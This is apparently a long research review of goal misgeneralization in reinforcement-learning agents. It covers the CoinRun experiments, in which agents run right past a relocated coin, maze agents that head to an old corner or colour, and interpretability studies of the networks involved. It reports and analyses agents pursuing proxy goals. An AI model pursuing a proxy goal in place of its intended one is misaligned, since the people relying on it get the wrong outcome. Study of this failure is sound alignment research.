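Adding tables of this kind to the set of devices wouldn't necessarily change the result. If every possible table had equal weight, the device mixture could only guess the direction in a square the path had not yet visited, giving each move a probability of 1/4. The goal description wins because specifying one square takes much less information than specifying 400 directions, and the same reasoning applies to AlphaGo's move-picking network. The test therefore distinguishes behaviour that a goal summarises compactly from incoherent behaviour, but it doesn't show whether planning or habit produced it.

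A model-free policy that earned low reward and passed the test would therefore count as a competent failure, but it might still be a habit.

Other behavioural measures have related limits. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a policy by how much better a goal predicts its actions than chance does. In its example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction of its moves has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score the maximum of 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it.

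If the candidate goals can refer to the policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some reward function rewards exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by allowing only goals about other things, such as where the mouse ends up. The gridworld similarly allows only squares as goals. But this restriction means that a goal missing from the list goes unnoticed. For example, an agent trying to collect keys might look aimless to an observer who considered only fixed destinations. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that whether a mouse looks goal-directed depends on the categories the observer starts with.

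MacDermott and colleagues also found that an optimal policy's score for reaching a goal fell as they widened the goal from one square to four. Reaching a goal is weak evidence of pursuing it when many policies would reach it. For the same reason, the cross-shaped maze provides little evidence about whether its rats failed competently.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses two methods of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other, instead of devices. It measures how much more likely the first method is to produce the policy in question. The first method can, for example, draw a reward function at random and then draw a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The result depends on which two methods are chosen, just as it depended on the choice of devices in the earlier approach.

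### How low is low reward?

The other half of the formal definition, low reward, gets less attention. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but never specify what counts as low. Marklund and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. An agent that does worse than this baseline has done some damage, though the damage may be as minor as a knocked-over vase.

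By that standard, the CoinRun agents did no damage. The game has no negative rewards, so an agent cannot score below zero. Their reward was low only compared with that of an agent that reliably gets the coin, but that is enough to call the outcome a failure.

### Skills the agent still has

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the same failure without mixtures, and for any learning system rather than only reinforcement learning. A system is capable of a task in some setting if it would do the task well there given a suitable prompt, or a small amount of further training relative to learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well, with no adjustment. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the system has the capabilities the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent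 with some other goal and not with the intended one.

None of this requires the system to represent a goal internally, and several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour. When choosing examples, Shah and colleagues also required the system to do nearly as well as possible at some non-trivial task, which rules out goals that any behaviour would satisfy.

Shah and colleagues' definition differs from the earlier one mainly in requiring that the system be able to achieve the *intended* goal. Suppose a CoinRun agent jumps and climbs well but has never learned to distinguish a coin from its surroundings. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, its run to the right-hand end would be goal misgeneralization, because the agent pursues some goal but earns little reward. Shah and colleagues would first ask whether a little training would get it to fetch coins from anywhere. If not, they would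 call it a capability failure.

Shah and colleagues' definition seems closer to what people mean by an agent that could do the right thing but does something else. But applying it takes an extra experiment, and it sets no threshold for how "quickly" the agent must be tuned to do the task. They call their account of capability provisional. The looser definition may be more useful for judging whether habits fail incoherently, because an agent that crosses every pit but cannot recognise a coin has still kept most of its skill.

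One of their examples shows both kinds of failure in the same agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world, often by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that bot skilfully around the obstacles and collected penalties. How the agent failed depended on what had changed, as it did for the rats that met a wall at one corner and an opening at another.

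A yes-or-no definition of goal misgeneralization fits some agents awkwardly. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to gather apples while monsters chased it. The training episodes were so short that monsters were almost always present and shields were nearly always worth picking up. In longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, though it still collected some apples. Its behaviour lay somewhere between pursuing the intended goal and fully preferring shields.

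### Can behaviour alone reveal a goal?

Both definitions face an objection that applies to any attempt to infer goals from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats a policy as the product of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions, mistakes included. The paper proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can output the same policy whatever reward function it receives.

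Applied to the CoinRun agent, this means that at least four accounts fit everything it does:

- It pursues the right-hand end and is good at getting there.
- It pursues the coin, but its planner has a fault that sends it to the right-hand end.
- It pursues nothing, and its planner simply outputs these moves.
- It is trying to avoid the right-hand end and always picks the worst available move.

The first account describes a competent failure, and the second describes a flaw in the agent's skill. Watching the agent in more levels wouldn't help us choose between them, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who already knows what the policy does in every situation.

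Choosing the simplest account of an agent's behavior isn't enough to identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. In any reasonable programming language, the account with no goal is among the simplest, since it needs little more than the policy itself. Reversing the signs of an account's planner and reward gives another account of about the same length. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a person is much longer than these degenerate ones, because it has to spell out all the person's biases. This argument is weaker in a gridworld, where a sensible account such as "heads for this square and sometimes slips" is very short. Simplicity doesn't count against that account, but other accounts are about as simple.

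The gridworld test rules out other explanations of its agents' behavior in advance by assuming that they err only at random and that their goals are always squares. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative and think people share many of them, which would explain why we often agree about what others want. The assumptions are safe for scripted paths, but a trained network could easily have systematic faults, which the test might misclassify as goals.

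The same objection came up in the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik's note on treating capability and objective as separate axes. One commenter asked why we should use two axes if a policy can't be split into a planner and a reward. The reply was that Armstrong and Mindermann rule out only a naive split, made without further assumptions, and that people have further information all the time. They can often tell incompetence from bad intentions, and they can experiment on a machine-learning system by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) or changing its prompt.

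This reply seems right about fine-tuning, because fine-tuning provides evidence that the theorem doesn't cover. It shows how easily a network's weights can be changed to produce different behaviour, which even a complete record of its current policy does not show. If a CoinRun agent learned to fetch coins from anywhere after training on a few extra levels, it would be much less plausible that it had lacked the skill. Shah and colleagues' definition calls for this experiment. The experiment still relies on the assumption that a network that learns something very quickly already had most of what it needed.

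In the same discussion, a commenter called William_S proposed inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour in the new setting, training a fresh system to do equally well by that reward, and measuring capability by the number of training steps. This proposal is more vulnerable to the objection because inferring the reward function already requires an assumption about how well the original system plans.

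The objection weakens claims about *which* goal an agent pursues more than it weakens the claim that its skills survived. On all four accounts of the CoinRun agent, the character still gets over the pits and past the enemies. This surviving skill conflicts with the idea that habits break down, and an observer can check for it without determining the agent's goal.

Later work on language models tries to measure skill separately. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses subtasks to estimate what each model can do, then measures how fully the model uses those abilities on a larger task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also starts by testing capabilities, on the grounds that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks an ability rather than a goal. It then alters the environment and uses probes,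 which are simple tools meant to read information about the goal from the network's internal activity.

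## CoinRun: moving right instead of going to the coin

In CoinRun, a character can cross a level without a mistake and still miss the coin, so researchers can judge an agent's skill separately from its goal. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, originally designed the game to test whether agents that had mastered some levels could play levels they had never seen. To do this, they wrote a program that can generate as many levels as needed.

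### The game and the network

The character starts at the far left of a level and the coin lies at the far right. The saws, chasms and pacing enemies between them are all fatal. A level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 steps. A very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish one.

Langosco and colleagues used the version of CoinRun from *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a family of 16 such games. At each step the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture and chooses one of 15 actions. The picture first passes through convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns in every part of it. Their output then goes to two smaller networks, the actor and the critic.

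Langosco and colleagues trained the agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. In every level, the coin was next to a wall at the right-hand end. Each round of PPO ran 256 copies of the game for 256 steps each, or 65,536 steps, so training took about 3,000 rounds.

The network has no memory and receives only the current image, not a stack of recent ones, so its policy maps that single image to a set of action probabilities. The network may still do a lot of computation to choose an action, but it has to start again at every step.

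According to the 2018 paper, an agent needs to know its own speed to play optimally, and the original game displayed the speed as two shaded squares in a corner of the picture. The later version leaves the squares out, so these agents have to judge their jumps from a still image. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a similar network without memory, trained on the original game, and found that it failed about one level in 200. In one of those failures, an enemy moved in front of a saw and briefly hid it. The character was already in the air, drifted too far to the right, and hit the saw when it reappeared.

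A network of this kind can't replay a memorised sequence of moves by counting them, as the rats in the shortened maze seemed to do with distance, but it can learn to recognise particular levels. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on 100 levels, the agents completed more than 99.9% of those but only 62% to 64% of new ones. The critic's estimate rose so smoothly along each level that the researchers suspected the network had memorised how far it was from the end, apparently by using irrelevant objects in the background. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed more than 99% of new levels. So with a training set of that size, agents learn a general skill of crossing levels, at least while the coin stays where it was in training.

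### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place that the character could reach. When the agents ran to the right-hand end without collecting it, they achieved nothing, because the level continued. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment, and their paper *CoinRun* (2023) shows an agent jumping up and down against the right-hand wall, with the coin it passed still visible behind it.

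To see how stable this behaviour was, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with different proportions of randomly placed coins. They counted competent failures, in which the agent missed the coin but reached the end of the level, and incoherent failures, in which it died or got stuck without reaching either.

The paper counts competent failures on the test levels but incoherent failures on the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end. (An earlier account, jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, says both counts come from the test.) If the paper's description is right, the count of incoherent failures doesn't show how often the agents died once the coin had moved. The competent failures are better evidence on that point, because in each one the agent crossed the whole level.

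Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 levels in a training set of the usual size) greatly reduced competent failure, and larger proportions reduced it further. Adam Shimi, commenting on the 2021 account, read its chart as showing a threefold drop. He also noticed that incoherent failures became more common as the share of random coins grew. He guessed that a few random coins teach an agent that going right isn't sufficient, but don't make it good at anything more complicated, and he wondered how one might test this.

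The 2% result also shows that a network without memory can learn to go after a coin in the middle of a level, since the agents that trained with some randomly placed coins had the same kind of network as the original agents. The lack of memory therefore doesn't explain why the original agents failed.

Shah and colleagues replicated the failure with V-MPO, another model-free method, and a network with a recurrent layer, which gave the agent memory. They averaged over ten training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 levels. Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level typically ignored a coin in the middle, while agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level collected coins wherever they were. So the failure isn't specific to PPO, and it doesn't depend on the agent forgetting a coin it has passed.

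### How many coins does an agent get by accident?

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, because many coins lie on the route. In the replication by Armstrong and colleagues, the standard agent, trained for as long as the original agents, got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels.

Armstrong and colleagues compared the trained agent with a crude policy that randomly alternates between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down, regardless of what is on the screen. The crude policy got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent did 3.63 percentage points better, and with so many test levels, that difference is too large to be plausibly explained by chance in which levels were chosen. But the trained agent survives longer and so passes more coins, which Armstrong and colleagues think may explain the whole difference.

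Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy on the ordinary game with its observations masked out, and it still scored 5 out of 10, which means it finished about half the levels without seeing them. Reaching the right-hand end therefore takes skill only in the other half.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline. They made the coin invisible and recorded how often the agent would have collected it without being able to respond to it. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, even when every training coin had been at the end of the level. At first, this seems to contradict the claim that the agents were ignoring the coin.

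One explanation is that the agents were weakly drawn to the coin. Perhaps they were slightly more likely to land on a platform that had one. This is compatible with the videos, since such agents could still jump over most coins that were out of their way.

The gap might also come from how failures are counted, because the paper's description of the baseline doesn't make clear whether deaths count as failures. Suppose an agent that can't see the coin plays 100 levels. It runs into the coin in 40, dies in 10, and reaches the end without the coin in 50. Its rate of competent failure is 50%. But if the baseline includes every level in which the agent didn't collect the coin, it is 60%, and the agent appears to do better than the baseline even though it ignores the coin.

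Shah and colleagues made the cleanest comparison. They tested the same agent with the coin visible and invisible, and the average reward was nearly identical. Deaths affect that average in the same way in both cases. However, they used a different training method and network, so their result doesn't show whether the original agents tended slightly toward the coin.

The numbers from Armstrong and colleagues don't settle it either, because their crude policy differs from the trained agent in skill as well as in what it can see. They note that their score is quite different from the original one. They also report that an author of the original paper confirmed the baselines differed and thought their scoring method was reasonable. The two results are consistent, since in both the trained agent did slightly better than a comparison policy that could not react to the coin. These agents probably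 collected most of their coins by accident, and any attraction to the coin was small.

Armstrong and colleagues mainly wanted to fix the problem. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, let an agent explore 50 of the altered levels without any reward. It then compared images from those levels with the training data and produced two guesses about what the reward had been for, which amounted to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of levels. The figure rose to 71.70% when a person picked which of two pictures matched the real goal and the agent trained on that guess for another 100,000 steps.

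This is also some evidence about the standard agent. The extra training was only a two-thousandth of the standard agent's 200 million steps, and afterwards the agent turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent stayed at the wall. CoinRun agents therefore seem close to meeting Shah and colleagues' condition that they could quickly learn to do the right thing. The comparison is imperfect because the ACE agent also received the last two images and a record of its action. The ACE agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

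### The critic and the permeable wall

An agent that runs to the right-hand end of a level might be heading for the wall, or it might be moving right until something stops it. Both lead to the same behaviour in an ordinary level, so Langosco and colleagues distinguished between them by examining the critic and then changing the wall.

Since only the coin carries a reward, a perfect estimate by the critic would be 10 multiplied by the chance of getting the coin, reduced by a tenth of a percent for each step still to go. If the coin is 100 steps away and the agent never fails, this comes to $10 \times 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.05. A step towards the coin then has an advantage of 0, because it is exactly what the critic expected. A step spent standing still has an advantage of about −0.009, and a fatal step has one of about −9.05. (Training rescales the rewards, which changes the size of these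 numbers but not their proportions.)

A fatal mistake therefore loses the agent about a thousand times as much value as a moment's delay, which gives it a strong incentive to learn to cross levels safely. All of these numbers would be the same if the critic recognised only the wall and not the coin. The two always appeared together during training, so the critic's predictions would have been equally good.

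Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also made attribution maps, which show how much the critic's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. These maps are hard to read in detail, and in some of them saws appeared to raise the critic's estimate, even though saws are hazards. Langosco and colleagues conclude from the maps only that the wall seems to matter more than the coin, which might still matter somewhat.

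If the actor had the same preference as the critic, it would go to the wall and stay there. To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around the 35th step, when the character was just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept going.

This favours "move right" over "reach the wall" as a description of what the actor does, because an agent heading for the wall should stop there, or turn round once it has gone past. But I would not rely only on the perfect score.

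In training, the level ended as soon as the character reached the wall, so the agent never had a chance to stop there or turn back. An agent that had learned to approach walls, but not to stay at them, might also have kept going through. Still, "move right" is the only candidate goal that correctly predicts what happened on the far side.

The actor and critic can disagree because the critic is used only during training. The critic's estimates rose towards the wall, and moving right was almost always the way to get there, so the actor could learn to move right without learning to seek the wall. Langosco and colleagues call the result a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They conclude that an actor might learn the wrong goal even from a critic that had learned the true value of the coin.

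Because the actor and critic disagree, asking what the agent as a whole values is also misleading. The critic assigns the highest value to the wall, but the actor moves past it. The actor alone determines the behaviour, so the agent's behavioural objective is "move right". Someone who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

### Evidence from inside the network

The earlier study by Hilton and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, they found a pattern of activity that responded to coins and raised the critic's estimate. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, raised the estimate from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook it for a coin.

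jbkjr and Langosco ran this published network on levels with moved coins. It behaved like their own agents, ignoring the coin unless it ran into it. A network can therefore contain something that looks like a coin detector, connected to its estimate of success, and still not go to the coin.

jbkjr and Langosco then applied Hilton and colleagues' tools to the altered levels. The coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate. Several patterns now responded to coins in combination with other things, such as saws or coloured ground, but none seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. They considered these results somewhat inconclusive.

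Jacob Hilton replied in the comments. He had no doubt about the behaviour, and agreed that the agent is best described as trying to get to the end of the level. But he had several reservations about the evidence from inside the network:

- The published network had trained on the original game, with the speed squares in the corner, while the altered levels came from the later version without them. The pictures were therefore less familiar to the network than the researchers had realised.
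- The researchers had used the altered levels both to choose which patterns to examine and to measure their effect on the critic. The original coin pattern might still have had some effect, but too weak a one for the method to select it. Hilton suggested choosing the patterns on ordinary levels instead.
- If the coin pattern did matter less, either it was responding less to moved coins or the critic was giving its response less weight. He expected a mixture of the two.
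- The tools illustrate each pattern with the images that activate it most strongly. A pattern that depends only slightly on coins may therefore have coins in most of its illustrations.

These points leave open why the critic is indifferent. They don't affect the permeable-wall test or the comparison of 950 images, because neither relies on finding a coin pattern.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent with PPO on the ordinary game, then let it ask an expert for help on levels with moved coins. In one set of experiments, it asked whenever its action probabilities showed it was unsure. It rarely asked near the coin and asked most often at the right-hand wall.

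Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realises at the wall that there is no coin. If their agent had no memory, as is standard for this game, that can't be quite right, because it would have no record of having looked for one. A simpler explanation is that in training the level always ended when the character reached the end wall, so the agent has never seen this picture before and no action has previously succeeded there.

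They also trained two helpers directly on the altered levels to decide at each step whether the agent or the expert should act. The first helper received the picture. It called the expert in 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the activity of the agent's penultimate layer. It called the expert less often when a coin was present (6.1% of steps) than when it was absent (13.4%), and seemed to rely on ledges instead. Training would have rewarded the second helper for using information about the coin if that layer had carried it in usable form, so Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin.

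This needn't contradict Hilton and colleagues, who found their coin pattern much earlier in the network. Information about the coin may be present in the middle layers and disappear before the last ones. The two studies also used different networks and versions of the game, which might explain the different results.

### What survived the shift

After the coin moved, the agents could still run, time their jumps and get past enemies. Shah and colleagues published videos in which the agent dodges monsters and obstacles to reach the end of the level, then stays there until time runs out and gets no reward. They picked some of these videos as good illustrations, but they also provide a random selection.

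The standard agent's skill wasn't perfect. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues show, the coin is on an edge with monsters behind it. The standard agent stays on the left and never gets past the monsters. The ACE agent jumps straight to the coin, which ends the level before the monsters can reach it.

The agents can also fail incoherently in CoinRun. In slides about their paper, Langosco and colleagues give an example in which they changed the contrast of the images and the agent's capabilities broke down. Changing the contrast affects every image the network receives, whereas moving the coin affects very few. For most of a level the coin is off the screen, as it was in training, and the pits, saws and enemies look the same as before. A network that maps each image to an action should therefore jump just as well when the coin is somewhere else.

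Crossing the level no longer reliably led to reward. The agents also had nothing useful to do once they reached the end, since no training level had continued past that point. It is less clear that they lost an ability to go to the coin. In training the coin was always at the end, so they may never have needed to learn it.

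## Mazes: going to a corner, or to a colour

An agent that only moves right gets a long way in CoinRun but would soon get stuck in a dead end in a maze, so an agent that crosses an unfamiliar maze must be choosing its turns. Langosco and colleagues ran two maze experiments. In one, the agent went to the corner where a piece of cheese used to be. In the other, it usually chose an object with the colour of its old goal over one with the goal's shape.

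### Cheese in the corner

Both experiments use Maze, a game from the same family as CoinRun. A program generates each maze on a grid from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares. A mouse starts at the bottom left and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the level. The network has the same design as in the CoinRun experiments, and its input is one small image of the whole maze.

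In the original game the cheese can be anywhere. Langosco and colleagues, following an idea from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, always put it in the upper right corner during training. They then tested the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

Reaching the corner took more skill than Packard and McGaugh's rats needed in their cross-shaped maze, where they ended up in an arm whichever way they turned. The mouse has to take the correct branch at every fork. But the agent practised exactly this journey, and moving the cheese changes a few pixels, not the route, so the test doesn't challenge the agent's skill much.

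Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese at a random spot in a square region at the upper right, whose side ranged from 1 to 15 squares. Agents trained with a larger region missed the cheese less often when tested with it anywhere in the maze. This is to be expected, because "go to the corner" earns the full reward in every training maze only if the cheese is always on the corner square. When the cheese can be anywhere in a 5-by-5 region, an agent that runs to the corner square will often miss it, so the network has to learn something about the cheese itself.

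The agent sometimes fails even when trained with a large region. Alex Turner, who later studied these networks, found a few runs in which the agent trained with a 15-by-15 region still didn't go to the cheese. Many of the smaller mazes fit entirely within a region of that size.

### A yellow gem or a red line

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, a visible object was no longer at its usual position, and the agents went to the position instead of the object. Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent could go wrong when position was no guide to the goal. They trained one to reach a yellow line that appeared in random places, then tested it in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red line. The agent took the gem in 89% of the 102 runs they counted.

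An early version of the paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), describes the same test with different objects. The agent trained on a yellow gem and then chose between a yellow star and a red gem. It always went to the star, except when it occasionally got stuck in a corner.

In the cheese maze, the cheese is still there at test time and still earns a reward, so an agent that misses it has failed by the game's own scoring. It is harder to say that the agent chose wrongly in the gem-and-line maze, which doesn't contain the old goal at all. In training, every object that earned a reward was both yellow and a line, and nothing showed which of these mattered. Langosco and colleagues call the result a failure only if the designer wanted an agent that collects lines. A designer who wanted it to collect yellow things would be satisfied,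 and one who wanted only yellow lines might have preferred it to leave both objects alone.

The same complaint applies, less strongly, to the other experiments. Koch and colleagues admit that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to single out the coin when the coin and the end of the level always went together. They answer that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard, and that realistic tasks will have such proxies too. That seems right as an account of the difficulty. But the ambiguity also means that "low reward", one half of the definition of competent failure, is undefined in the gem-and-line maze until someone decides what each object is worth. Competence, the other half, is easier to judge, because the agent found its way to one of the two objects, regardless of which one its designers preferred.

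Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reproduce the 89% result and noticed that the game shrinks the picture before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking completely erased the line about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. They therefore consider the original result relatively weak.

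A rough calculation suggests the agent's preference for the gem is stronger than that. Suppose the two objects vanish independently, and the agent goes to whichever one it can see. It sees only the gem in 40% of mazes, both objects in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. If it picks at random whenever it sees both or neither, it reaches the gem in 65% of mazes. If it always chooses the gem when it sees both, and picks at random only when it sees neither, it reaches the gem in 85%. The reported 89% is much closer to 85% than to 65%.

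Ramanauskas and Şimşek then removed the problem. They used 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends, drew both objects in pure colours that survived the shrinking, and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. The agents generally kept their skill, taking 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random.

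When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. The researchers explain this by how the network receives colour, rather than by a switch from colour to shape. The network receives the picture as three grids, one each for the brightness of red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so in the green grid, a green line looks just like the yellow line from training. In the red grid, the green line is dark and only the gem shows up. A network that happened to rely on the green grid would therefore detect its old goal in the green line, while one that relied on the red grid would detect a partial match only in the gem.

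If that is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also tend to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Another 100 agents, trained on black backgrounds, showed this pattern, and one preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained agents on a red line, which shows up in only one of the three grids when the background is black. They expected no ambiguity, but those agents still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers don't know why.

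It is therefore too simple to say that the agent uses colour to decide where to go, even in this small game. The result also doesn't hold for every maze agent. Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually mattered more than colour.

The altered colours also produced some incoherent failures. When the line was blue, some of the 100 agents lost part of their skill. In another batch of 512 agents, trained on a white line, one did worse than moving at random when both lines in the test were pure red, green or blue. The same training procedure and a change of colour can lead to both kinds of failure.

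### A network that usually found the cheese

Langosco and colleagues' account of the cheese maze suggests that the cheese does not influence where the agent goes. This fits the networks trained with the cheese on or right beside the corner square, but not the one that later researchers examined most closely. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies that network, which Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in a 5-by-5 region.

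They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept those with a decision square, a fork where it had to choose between the route to the cheese and the route to the corner. They also left out mazes with the cheese inside the training region. In the remaining 5,239 runs, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. The mazes they left out were mostly easier, because the cheese was on the way to the corner or close to it, so the success rate over all mazes was probably higher.

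Short retellings of the experiment tend to omit this, and the accompanying pictures can also mislead. In the forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) warn that their example mazes give a somewhat slanted view because they picked interesting ones, and that the network goes to the cheese in many test mazes.

The agent's successes are better evidence that its skill survives than its failures are. An agent that goes to the corner repeats a trip it has made many thousands of times. When it leaves that route for cheese in a part of the maze where it never found any in training, it has to apply its skill to a new destination.

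Mini and colleagues wanted to know whether the choice at the fork was random. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the agent reaches the cheese as

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2 + b_3 d_3)}}$$

where $d_1$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the upper right corner, $d_2$ is the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, $d_3$ is the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the $b$s are weights chosen to fit the data. The weights on all three distances were negative, so the agent was less likely to reach cheese that was further away in any of these senses. On mazes held back from the fitting, the regression predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. Someone who always guessed "reaches the cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time.

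Using the three distances removes more than a third of the prediction errors, so the agent's choice is not purely random. The prediction is still wrong in more than one maze in six. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because the agent samples each move from the network's output probabilities.

The number of steps might also matter simply because an agent that makes random slips is more likely to complete a short route than a long one, whatever it is pursuing. To check this, Grietzer and Turner (2023), in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, edited mazes by hand to lengthen the route from the fork to the cheese while keeping every straight-line distance the same. They looked only at the probability of the first move towards the cheese, which reliably fell as the route got longer.

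### Is there one goal behind the choices?

An agent with fixed values could still go to different places in different mazes. It might assign one value to the cheese and another to the corner, and discount each by the time it takes to get there. Cheese $n$ steps away would then be worth $\gamma^n$ times its full value. The agent's choices should therefore depend on the number of steps, not on straight-line distance. Cheese two squares away behind a wall, but fourteen steps away by the only route, should attract it no more than cheese at the end of a fourteen-step corridor.

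Mini and colleagues report that straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese matters even after allowing for the number of steps, and conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. Grietzer and Turner describe the evidence for this influence as weak. Removing that distance from the regression lowers its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and when they repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs, removing it made no difference.

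The distance from the cheese to the corner is a better reason to doubt the simple account. Without it, accuracy in predicting the agent's choice drops to 75.9%. Turner and colleagues show one maze in which the agent makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another in which it doesn't go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner. If the agent were discounting fixed values, its own distance from the corner should affect its choice, but the distance from the fork to the corner, taken alone, predicted slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". Also, at the discount rate used in training, an extra twenty steps would reduce the reward by only about 2%, which is hardly enough to make an agent give up cheese that it values more than the corner.

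Grietzer and Turner suggest a more elaborate goal that might fit. The agent would gain something on every turn for being close to the corner and a fixed amount for standing on the cheese. It would also discount the future and not know that the cheese ends the level. They doubted that this would predict the details but hadn't tested it. In some mazes, the agent goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. Turner and colleagues say they were slow to notice this because they had dismissed such cases as exceptions.

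### Tracking the cheese inside the network

If the cheese really attracts the agent, something in the network should encode the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network that outputs 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, called activations, that roughly preserves the layout of the picture, so a high number in one part of the grid corresponds to something in that part of the maze. The layer produces 32,768 activations in total.

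They moved the cheese around, watched the grids, and found eleven channels whose high numbers moved with it. This shows only a correlation. The rest of the network might not use these channels, or might use them for something else, such as locating the walls.

To find out, they ran the network on one maze, paused it at this layer, and replaced the eleven channels' values with those from a different maze. Then they let the network finish and recorded which move it ranked highest at the fork. If the channels matter only because they indicate where the cheese is, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, even though the walls are different. Values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent behave as if the cheese had moved there.

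Over 200 mazes, the most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The 40% isn't a success rate, because moving real cheese wouldn't always change the best first move either. For instance, when the other maze had its cheese far from the upper right, the agent often ignored the implanted location and went to the corner, much as it ignores real cheese far from that corner. The 11% shows that either the channels carry something besides the location of the cheese or the swap itself disturbs the network a little.

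A second comparison gave a weaker result. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the agent's move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

For the random channels, the location of the cheese made almost no difference, as it should if they don't track it. For the tracking channels, it made a difference in the expected direction, but a smaller one than Mini and colleagues had hoped. Averaging over all squares may hide the effect, since most squares have only one sensible way to go and the cheese matters mainly at a few forks. The researchers also suspect that the channels they picked have a large influence of every kind.

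In one experiment, the researchers set a single activation to 5.5 at a chosen place in the grid of one of the eleven channels and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, although nobody had trained it to respond to such a change.

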